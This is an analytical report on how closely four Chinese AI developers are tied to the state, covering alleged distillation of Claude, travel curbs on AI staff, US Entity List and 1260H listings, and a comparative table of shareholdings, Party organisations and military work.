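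On 10 November Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, this time inside China. Lianhe Zaobao's *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片* gives the fullest summary of the report. The evidence came from two loan agreements that Lingmeixin, the servers' owner, signed with Beijing Zhongguancun Bank on 4 August. The bank filed them with a central-bank database two days later. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an American licence to export the servers.

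The documents valued the 32 servers at 432 million yuan, or 13.5 million each, which The Standard put at roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. Such a price would fit a market in which buyers have few legal sources. Servers of this type normally hold eight chips, so the 32 would hold 256, only about 1% of the number in the cluster that Moonshot reportedly uses through Alibaba.

Moonshot disputed the documents. Its spokesperson said that it currently had no commercial relationship with Lingmeixin and had neither taken part in the loans and guarantees nor known about them. Moonshot was not a party to the two loan agreements, so a borrower could have used a famous customer's name to make a loan look safer. But the denial does not directly address whether Moonshot rented servers in August. The filings no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked for comment on 3 November,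 but that does not establish whether the earlier mention was accurate.

### Misconduct and state direction

If all these accusations are true, Moonshot deceived its customers, broke Anthropic's terms of service and may have helped others to break American export law. It had commercial reasons for all of it, because Claude's answers are useful training data and chips were scarce. The US government responded by threatening sanctions, but neither Anthropic, in its reports, nor Kratsios, in his published statement, alleges that Chinese officials ordered the conduct. Evidence of state direction would include an official's request, state payment for the work or a transfer of the results to the army.

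The accused companies' varied ownership also points to commercial motives. They include a conglomerate with no known large state shareholder, a company partly owned by several city funds, and start-ups backed mostly by private money. All of them wanted to catch up with the same American models. Beijing could have given them all the same instruction, but competition is enough to explain why they acted alike.

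A reported Chinese investigation is better evidence on this point. In September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating the two companies for sending user data to Claude. The regulator summoned all seven developers that Anthropic had named, but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* relayed that officials visited both companies' offices to question executives and staff. The officials feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States, possibly in breach of China's data security laws.

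The report still rests on The Information's unnamed sources, and The Standard's account does not independently confirm it. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, noted that neither company had commented, that her publication had not verified the story, and that the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

If the report is accurate, the regulator is unlikely to have approved the relaying. A state that controlled Moonshot closely would not want it to send the PLA's surveillance records to an American company. The timing also suggests that the regulator learned of the practice from Anthropic's report, which came out 12 days before the news of the investigation. In that case, neither state shareholders nor any Party branch had alerted the regulator.

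The investigation also shows how much power the state has without owning shares, since officials could enter both companies' offices and question their executives based on a foreign competitor's report. Officials may still tolerate distillation. Alibaba allegedly ran by far the largest distillation campaign but was not the focus of the inquiry. The regulator seems to have objected to Chinese data leaving the country, not to the copying of American models, and the commerce ministry was defending Chinese companies against accusations of such copying.

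## Limits on foreign travel by AI staff

Chinese officials can decide whether an AI company's executives and researchers may leave the country. Public knowledge of these limits comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to news organisations, and otherwise from a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet.

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 March 2025 | Officials advise AI leaders to avoid the United States | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
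| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | The Information, unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Authorities bar two founders of Manus from leaving | Financial Times |
| May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private firms need approval to travel | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | New exit and entry rules take effect | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Some of their families need approval too | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |

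### Warnings and passports in 2025

The first reports appeared weeks after DeepSeek released R1. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, in 2018 at Washington's request (Asia Business Daily, *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*). The same article says that those who travelled anyway had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned.

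GZERO Media (2025) noted that at that stage officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had issued warnings, but there was no official ban. All four companies are based in two of these regions, Zhipu and Moonshot in Beijing and DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang.

The passport report concerned only DeepSeek. NDTV, citing The Information, reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder said nobody had confirmed whether the order came from DeepSeek's managers or the government, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees it covered.

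DeepSeek had its own reason to keep its researchers, but limits on foreign travel would not stop them from moving to Chinese rivals, which later hired some of them. The limits make more sense as a way to keep foreign companies from hiring the researchers and to prevent leaks abroad, and both the company and the government would have wanted that.

### The founders of Manus

Manus is an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. After Meta bought it for $2 billion, the Chinese authorities investigated the purchase and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that officials demanded in April that Meta undo the deal.

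Many later articles state the exit ban as fact but add no independent evidence for it. If the Financial Times is right, moving a company's headquarters abroad gives its founders little protection once they are back in China. The same would apply to Alibaba, whose parent company is in the Cayman Islands.

### Approval before travelling

*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said government agencies were telling certain founders, researchers and executives that they needed approval before travelling abroad. Some AI engineers at private companies had already been reporting their foreign trips to the authorities. The report gave Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples.

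Officials list people they judge critically important to the country, rather than selecting them only by seniority or employer. Bloomberg's sources did not identify which agencies make this judgment, and it was unclear how many people or which jobs the list covered. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes a related practice in which employers ask top engineers to hand in their passports, saying their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. Some employers present this as company policy and others as government guidance, so an engineer may not know who is imposing the restriction.

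In September Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's approval to travel, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Two sources said officials had already notified several people, and others said the list would grow. It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk wrote on 1 October that Chinese officials had not publicly confirmed it.

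Both reports come from Bloomberg and rest on unnamed sources. The sources were specific about who needed approval and open about what they didn't know, which makes the reports more credible, but there is no published list or order to check them against.

### What the September rules say

Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation in July, and Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on July 31. Much of the 19-article regulation covers other matters, such as safety warnings for tourists and false visa applications. Article 4 is the most relevant to AI staff.

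Under Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026, Chinese text with English translation), the commerce ministry or another department of the State Council may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave the country if that person has broken the rules on export control or on importing and exporting technology in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The immigration authorities enforce the decision.

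The word "may" means the department does not have to show actual harm. The article also sets no time limit for these bans, but bans on its other two grounds, such as crossing the border illegally, must last between six months and three years.

As worded, the article allows exit bans only after a breach of export rules. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The Japanese export-control body CISTEC reads the article more broadly, as clearly allowing bans on anyone who might threaten national security, even without such a breach. The text favours Song and Guan's reading. The disagreement may matter little in practice, however, because the older exit and entry law already allows bans on security grounds without a breach of export rules.

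Article 6 requires the department to tell the person in writing why it has imposed the ban and how to challenge it, unless the notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A case about advanced AI could easily fall within the national security exception. Hamamoto (2026) suggests in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* that someone could learn of a ban only at the airport.

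None of this creates the approval list that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan write that the regulation introduces no new approval system, and they distinguish an employer's travel approvals and passport custody from a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce. Newtalk presents the September rules as the legal justification for the wider controls. That is doubtful for family members, since a husband or daughter who has broken no export rule falls outside this part of Article 4. Officials may be relying on the older law, or expecting that few people would travel after an agency told them not to.

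How the authorities use the new power is still unknown. Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control software, searched for implementing rules and reported cases but had found none by 6 November 2026. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how widely China applies the rules only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

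### Power that does not depend on ownership

Liang Wenfeng can outvote every other shareholder in DeepSeek, and Alibaba has no known large state shareholder, but an employee of either company whom officials had put on the list would still need approval to travel abroad. The approval rule therefore narrows the differences between the four companies, because it gives the state some control over important people wherever they work. If the list applies to individuals regardless of employer, it should still cover a researcher who leaves Alibaba for a small start-up with no state investors.

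Someone who needs approval to attend a conference, visit a customer or take their children on holiday has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it. That could make it harder to refuse another request, such as one for user data. This is only an inference, as none of the reports describes officials using travel approval to get something they wanted from a company.

The power to refuse staff travel abroad does not give officials the vote on a company's directors or the formal say over its products that shares or contracts can provide, so the companies still differ in these other ties to the state.

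The controls may also work against Beijing's goals. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

### Protection against leaks

A less sinister explanation for the travel limits is that the government may simply want to keep valuable technology in China and may not trust private companies to do so. If so, the limits show that Beijing sees the companies as a risk.

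Much of the evidence is consistent with the view that the limits are meant to prevent technology leaks. The fears reported in 2025 were about leaks and detention. Bloomberg's sources called preventing technology leaks a key policy goal, though they did not necessarily link the approval rule to Manus. An official explanation of the September rules, reposted in machine translation by the brokerage Webull, mentions people who illegally transfer technology after leaving China. Asia Times (2026) also interprets the rules as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from taking their knowledge abroad.

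The Manus case gives Beijing a reason to distrust founders as well, because Manus's founders sold an American company something that officials wanted to keep. If the government were sure its companies would obey, it would have less need to decide which of their people may travel.

The family rule fits this explanation less well. Few spouses or children know how to train a frontier model, so restricting their travel protects few secrets directly. The rule makes it harder for an expert to move abroad with their family, and Newtalk reports that some observers see this as its real purpose. Officials could also fear that a foreign government would detain a relative to put pressure on the expert.

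Even if the restrictions are meant only to prevent leaks, officials can still use them to keep people in China. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba works for the state, but stronger evidence that the state has power over their most important staff. Better evidence of political use would be officials refusing a travel request after an unrelated dispute, for instance after a founder had publicly criticised a regulator.

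### Moonshot, Zhipu and cleared staff elsewhere

Neither Bloomberg report names Moonshot or Zhipu. This is weak evidence that their staff can travel freely, because Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek only as examples. According to the September report, the people affected include prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies, which could easily describe Moonshot's Yang Zhilin or the leaders of Zhipu. It is reasonable to assume that some staff at both companies need approval, but nobody has reported it. The published rules cover Chinese citizens at all four companies equally.

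Other governments also restrict travel by people who know secrets. In the United States, people with security clearances must generally report private trips abroad, and many need approval first. But they accept those conditions when they take the clearance and can give it up, and the usual penalty for breaking the rules is losing it. The people on the Chinese list may not have applied for secret work, and the criteria for choosing them are not public.

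Hamamoto compared the published export rules and found that the United States and Japan restrict sharing controlled technology with foreigners but have no equivalent rule to stop people who hold it from leaving.

The closest precedent is in China itself, which has long limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned firms, as well as their families. Those employees mostly work for the state, but in 2026 researchers at private companies reportedly began to face similar limits.

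## What the US blacklists say about each company

By late November 2026 the US government had put only one of the four developers, Zhipu, on the Entity List. Alibaba's parent company was on the Pentagon's 1260H list, and one of its Singapore subsidiaries was on the Entity List. No public report placed DeepSeek or Moonshot on either. The lists aren't a reliable ranking of state ties, because each has its own legal test and trade talks with Beijing have influenced which decisions officials publish and when.

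### How a company gets on each list

The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if officials have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A significant risk that it will become involved is enough, according to *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that runs the list. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

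The committee can lawfully consider diplomacy because the test includes foreign policy. The January 2025 rule that listed Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025) also removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the list, which Commerce said would make energy cooperation with India easier.

A listing restricts what others may send to the company. Officials start from a presumption of refusal when an exporter applies for a licence to supply Zhipu. The listing does not stop anyone from buying Zhipu's products or downloading its weights, but an American customer might need a licence to send controlled technical data to Zhipu's hosted service.

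Congress created the 1260H list in a defence law for the 2021 fiscal year, and the Pentagon must publish it every year until the end of 2030. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) briefly states why each company is listed. To be listed, a company must do commercial business and operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, so a company with no American operations cannot be listed however closely it works with the Chinese army. It must also have a qualifying link to the army or to certain government bodies, or be what the law calls a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

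State ownership and "affiliation" are both such links, and the notice includes no percentages. China Mobile's parent is on the list because the state owns and controls it, while Alibaba, which has no known large state shareholder, is there because of indirect affiliation. The list also doesn't show which companies the listed companies invest in. China Mobile, China Telecom and the battery maker CATL are all on it, and each owns part of DeepSeek.

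A 1260H listing imposes no formal sanctions. Under recent US law, the Pentagon may not contract directly with listed companies from late June 2026, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties, according to a Reuters report in The Telegraph India. The listing can damage a company's reputation with other customers, though the drone maker DJI remained popular with American consumers after the Pentagon listed it in 2022. Removal doesn't necessarily clear a company, because the Pentagon also drops companies that have changed their names or stopped operating in the United States.

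Neither legal test covers what is in a model's weights, how well it resists misuse or how its maker handles users' data. The table shows the status in late November 2026 of the four developers, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the Beijing city government supports.

| Organisation | List | Date | Stated ground | Status in late November 2026 |
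|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu and nine related firms | Entity List | 16 January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research | Listed |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List | 25 March 2025 | Developing AI and chips for users with military ties | Listed, with no removal reported |
| Alibaba Group | 1260H list | 8 June 2026 | Affiliation with two government bodies | Listed, with a lawsuit pending |
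| Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary | Entity List | 23 November 2026 | Risk of diverting advanced chips | Listed, though Alibaba promises a legal challenge |
| DeepSeek | Entity List, approved only | 2025 | None published | Not listed |
| Moonshot | None, threatened only | July 2026 | Alleged copying of American AI | No listing or sanctions reported |

### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

The US Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu four days before President Biden left office. It gave the same reason for all ten firms covered by the rule, that they advance China's military modernisation through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The rule names no army unit, contract or product, and it does not mention the city funds that by then owned about a tenth of Zhipu.

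The committee may have had evidence of work for the army that it could not publish, or it may have reasoned that any leading Chinese AI laboratory helps the military in the long run. The published wording fits either explanation, so the listing is weak evidence of military work at Zhipu, though it is a reason to look for more.

The Trump administration used similar reasoning two months later, when it listed 80 organisations from several countries. It accused 12 of them of developing AI, supercomputers and chips for Chinese users with "close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*, an AFP report, named the Beijing Academy among the 12. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* says the academy was listed specifically on the grounds that it was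 developing large models and advanced chips to support military modernisation. The academy said it was "shocked" and called the decision baseless, according to Finance News Network's *US Blacklists Chinese Firms, Citing AI Risks*.

An Entity List entry applies to the firms it names, so related companies can fall outside it. After the United States listed the server maker Sugon in 2019, some of its executives set up Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and sold to Sugon's customers until Commerce listed Nettrix in 2025. Zhipu's Tianjin subsidiary, one of its largest, is not among the ten firms in the January 2025 rule.

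Commerce tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by blacklisted companies (Federal Register, 2025). The rule would have covered the Tianjin subsidiary if Zhipu owned at least half of it. On 30 October, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce that included suspending some export controls, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and exporters need to check whether it did.

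A listing can also change the state ties that people use it to measure, because a company that cannot easily buy American technology has more reason to seek help from Chinese officials. Hangzhou's city-backed investors put money into Zhipu two months after its listing, but other city funds had already invested, so the listing may have made little difference to the Hangzhou investors.

### Alibaba's delayed listing

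The Pentagon decided that Alibaba belonged on the 1260H list eight months before it published the decision. Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told the heads of the congressional armed services committees about it in a letter dated 7 October 2025, according to Perfil's *El Pentágono apunta a Alibaba, Baidu y BYD*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish. The letter also named the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and five others. Trump and Xi reached their truce about three weeks later.

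In February 2026, with Trump's visit to Beijing pending, the Pentagon posted a list that included Alibaba and withdrew it almost at once. A Pentagon spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that officials had taken it down to review it for updates, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, and the Pentagon published the list on 8 June. Reuters found that the only change was the addition of two memory-chip makers. That does little to explain a four-month delay, so the summit is the more likely reason, though no official has confirmed it.

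The June notice gives two grounds for listing Alibaba. The first is that it is "indirectly affiliated" with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the central government's state-owned companies. The second is that it contributes to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the industry ministry. Baidu's entry has the same wording. The notice does not explain the affiliations, and the industry ministry regulates every large internet company in China.

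The entry also omits Alibaba's publicly documented ties to the state, such as the golden shares in two subsidiaries and the Party committee. Unlike the White House memo, it does not accuse Alibaba of working for the army, although other entries, such as the one for the arms maker Norinco, cite direct affiliation with the People's Liberation Army. The listing adds very little for a reader who already knows Alibaba's shareholders and government business.

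When the Pentagon's conclusion leaked in November 2025, Alibaba told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Alibaba rejects allegation as 'no basis'* (2025), that a listing would not affect its business because it sold nothing to the US military. The listing did affect its lobbying, however, because US law restricts Pentagon contractors from hiring lobbyists who also represent listed companies. After June, Alibaba ended relations with dozens of Washington lobbyists, according to Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026), which cites Reuters.

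### Apex, Megaspeed and rented chips

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven firms in South-east Asia to the Entity List, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. The main target was Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that the US government has investigated since 2024 over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users.

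The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* traced Apex's ownership through a Cayman Islands cloud company to Alibaba Group. Apex had close ties to Megaspeed. Corporate records showed that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex in June 2024 as security for a contract. Apex also provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars in capital, and Alibaba rented access to Nvidia chips through Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. Washington had long allowed such rentals.

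Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* noted that the rule describes no specific violation by Apex, and Bloomberg also found it unclear why officials had listed it. The financial links explain the suspicion but don't prove that anyone moved chips illegally.

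If Apex did divert chips, Alibaba had an obvious commercial motive, because it needs computing power to train and run Qwen. The published reason for the listing does not mention the Chinese state, so the listing is evidence about how Alibaba may have obtained hardware, but only weak evidence about its ties to Beijing.

American politics strongly influenced when Commerce listed Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but Commerce did not list it for another 17 months. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China. (China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated.) He returned within two weeks, and Commerce published the listing hours later. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that lawmakers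 had been asking why Megaspeed was not on the list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China.

The listing may also be weaker than earlier ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the rule lacks a footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made products containing US technology. Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips, and he doubted the rule would stop Megaspeed from buying them. Commerce rejected this, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* agrees that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. But it concludes that Megaspeed may still be able to buy less powerful foreign-made chips and some networking equipment.

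Another rule, which took effect four days before the Apex listing, could matter more to the four developers. Companies now need a US licence to ship advanced chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule is meant to limit Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips outside China, and Commerce said it came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It could affect DeepSeek and Moonshot if they rent computing power in those countries, even though neither is on the Entity List.

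### DeepSeek's unpublished listing

The committee that controls the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the Commerce Department has never published the decision. Reuters revealed this in June 2026, in a report carried by The Straits Times, and said that more than 100 other companies had also been approved but not listed. At least 75 of the Chinese companies awaiting listing make advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models.

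Reuters' sources attributed the delay to trade relations. They said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The bureau did not directly answer questions about the delay. The sources are unnamed, but Trump later gave the same motive in public when he defended Lutnick, which makes their account more credible.

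Approval needs only a majority, so not every department necessarily found the case against DeepSeek convincing. No one has published the committee's reason, so it is unclear whether it was the alleged support for the Chinese military, the alleged evasion of chip controls, or both. Until Commerce publishes the listing, the special licence requirement does not apply to DeepSeek, though the general controls on advanced chips still do.

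Timing may therefore explain much of why Zhipu is on the list and DeepSeek is not. The committee approved Zhipu at the end of an administration that was adding Chinese companies freely. If it had approved Zhipu in late 2025, Zhipu might still be waiting to be listed, like DeepSeek. DeepSeek's absence from the list is not a sign that US officials examined the company and found nothing.

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish the 1260H list every year, so officials could delay Alibaba's listing for only a limited time during the dispute. The Entity List has no annual deadline, and being on it has more serious consequences for a company, which gives Beijing more reason to object to a listing and Washington more reason to delay one.

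### The threat against Moonshot

Moonshot has faced threats but is not on any published US blacklist. In July 2026, the White House accused it of distilling American models. Bessent then said that Chinese companies that illegally copied American AI could face sanctions or be put on the Entity List, according to Singh in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Commerce also began investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels. Treasury sanctions would be much harsher than either list, since they usually freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it.

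By late November, nobody had reported that the government had carried out the threat. Officials may still be investigating, they may lack evidence that would stand up in court, or they may be holding back for the same diplomatic reasons as with DeepSeek. If Commerce did list Moonshot on these grounds, it would be for alleged copying and chip purchases, not ties to the state.

### Beijing's objection and the court cases

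The Chinese government rejects both lists. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of drawing up discriminatory lists to suppress Chinese companies. After a report that the US was moving to hold off on blacklisting DeepSeek, a Chinese academic told Global Times that holding off would be "a positive signal" for relations between the two countries (*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026).

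China also retaliated. On 22 June its commerce ministry put ten American entities on its own export-control list, and its finance ministry took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US Department of War over 1260H tag*. The commerce ministry said this was a response to the Pentagon's list. US officials now have a reason to consider Beijing's reaction before publishing another listing.

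Beijing's complaint does not address the specific allegations, but American judges have found fault with some of the Pentagon's designations. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge in Washington temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company listed in June. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that the judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient and thought WuXi was likely to win its claim that the decision was arbitrary. The Pentagon also briefly removed the sensor maker Hesai from the list after it sued, then listed it again.

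Alibaba sued on 23 June in a federal court in California. It argued that the designation was arbitrary, that the law was unconstitutionally vague, and that the limits on lobbying violated its right to free speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). On 26 October Judge Eumi Lee blocked the lobbying limits while the case continues. She left Alibaba on the list because she first wanted to examine the administrative record, the evidence behind the Pentagon's decision. The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports that the challenge to the listing is still before the court.

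The WuXi ruling shows that a judge may check whether the evidence supports the Pentagon's grounds. It does not decide Alibaba's case, because the Pentagon cited different facts for each company and the California court need not follow a judge in Washington. The government told the California court on 30 July that it had produced the administrative record. If the judge describes that record in her ruling, outsiders may learn what the Pentagon meant by Alibaba's "indirect" affiliation with SASAC.

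## How the four companies compare

The table below compares the four companies on shareholdings, Party organisations, customers, military work and power over staff. It leaves out the US lists because they are weak evidence of state ties. Trade talks have affected which listings Washington publishes, and the row on military work already includes the allegation behind Zhipu's listing, so scoring the listing as well would count the allegation twice.

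Each entry is current as of late November 2026 and begins with the kind of evidence behind it. "Filing" means a company register, a stock-exchange document or another formal record. "Official" means an on-the-record statement by a government body. "Anonymous" means unnamed sources or a leaked document. "Inference" means that a rule covering every company makes the entry likely, but there is no evidence about this company in particular.

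| | DeepSeek | Zhipu | Alibaba | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State equity and votes** | Filing: about 4.8%, nearly all without votes | Filing: 9% to 18%, one vote per share | Filing: no known holder of 5% or more; 1% stakes in two subsidiaries | Press: perhaps 6% through one fund, plus stakes of unknown size |
| **Party organisation** | Inference: probably a branch | Filing: articles provide for one | State media, at third hand: committees in Hangzhou and Beijing | Inference: probably a branch |
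| **Government revenue** | Official: public offices use its models; income unknown | Filing: 73.7% from on-premises systems; state's share not separated | Filing: not reported separately | Investors' adviser: growth came from subscribers and developers; state's share unknown |
| **Military work** | Anonymous: US official alleges support. Filing: army tenders mention its models | Official: US rule alleges help with military modernisation | Anonymous: leaked US memo alleges help with operations | Nothing found |
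| **State control over staff** | Anonymous: passports held, travel needs approval | Official: exit rules apply | Anonymous: travel needs approval | Official: exit rules apply |

No entry in the military row documents a developer working for the Chinese army.

Moonshot's shareholders are the least certain entry in the top row. Sina's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* (2026), reposted from the newspaper China Times, reports that a Shenzhen investment fund holds 11.76% of the company. The national social security fund supplied 29.37% of that fund's money and a Shenzhen city fund 22.03%, which gives the two public bodies an indirect interest of about 6% in Moonshot. The investment fund's managing partner, not its backers, decides how to vote the shares. It is unclear whether the 11.76% refers to Moonshot's Chinese company or to the whole group, which may have an offshore parent.

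The National AI Industry Investment Fund probably owns part of Moonshot too. Seoul Shinmun's *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the fund was a major investor in the July round. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally by the investment newsletter Zhantou Guancha, lists the fund as the lead investor. Neither source gives the size of the fund's stake.

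### Measuring ties beyond shareholdings

Scholars of Chinese business have long doubted that shareholdings show how close a company is to the state. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) found that large, successful state-owned and private companies were much alike on four traits usually expected to separate them: market dominance, subsidies, closeness to state power, and carrying out state policy. It concluded that the state has less control over its own companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

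The telecoms manufacturer ZTE is one of Milhaupt's examples. Borkson, summarising his argument, writes that ZTE's ultimate owners were 51% state and 49% private, so the label "state-owned" is a poor guide to who runs it. State-owned companies also sometimes ignore government policy, notably on real estate.

Alibaba is the only one of the four that clearly has the first trait, market dominance. Subsidies are hard to compare because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no accounts. All four are close to power in some way. Liang Wenfeng and Jack Ma have met Xi, Zhipu's leaders have met Li Qiang, and Moonshot's founder has appeared four times on state television's main evening news, according to the headline of the Sina repost. In *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), filed under its former name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu describes its planned Shanghai listing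 as "actively responding to national development strategies". Chinese companies often write this way, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Zhipu would do if policy and profit conflicted.

Milhaupt and Zheng attribute these similarities to "capture", in which companies win favours from the state, and not only to the state commanding companies. This explanation fits Zhipu, whose city shareholders reportedly helped it win customers. It has fit Alibaba less well since regulators stopped Ant's listing in 2020.

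*Party-state capitalism in China*, a later work by the political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, deals better with that episode. They argue from policy changes and cases, without a statistical test, that the Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic development and uses its power to discipline private capital. In a 2020 paper making the same argument, Rithmire names three signs of this: the Party-state encroaches on markets, the functions and interests of state and private owners blend, and dealings with foreign capital become political.

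The encroachment is clearest at Alibaba, in the golden shares at its media units and the treatment of Ant. The blending is visible at DeepSeek and Moonshot, since the same state funds and telecoms operator now invest in both. Politicised dealings with foreigners affect every developer, because Beijing has demanded that Meta undo its purchase of Manus and has threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies. The theory is less useful for ranking the four, since it describes pressure on all private companies and does not measure how much each one faces.

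In *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) used company registration records to find private owners who share an investment with the state. The records covered every registered firm in 2013 and 2019 and identified each owner, so the economists could follow chains of ownership from one firm to the next. The largest private owners had direct equity ties to state owners. Somewhat smaller ones invested alongside those large private owners, and the smallest had no ties.

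According to *The Rise of the State-Connected Private Sector in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, over 100,000 private owners had direct ties to the state in 2019 and held 15% of China's registered capital. Another 3.5 million had indirect ties and held a further 18%.

By this measure, the four companies differed in early 2025. Zhipu's founders already owned shares alongside city funds. Two Alibaba subsidiaries had state shareholders, and its affiliate Ant had set up a credit agency with the central bank and Tencent. Moonshot was at least indirectly connected to the state through Alibaba, while DeepSeek had no known tie. By November 2026, state investors had also put money into DeepSeek and Moonshot, so all four companies had direct ties.

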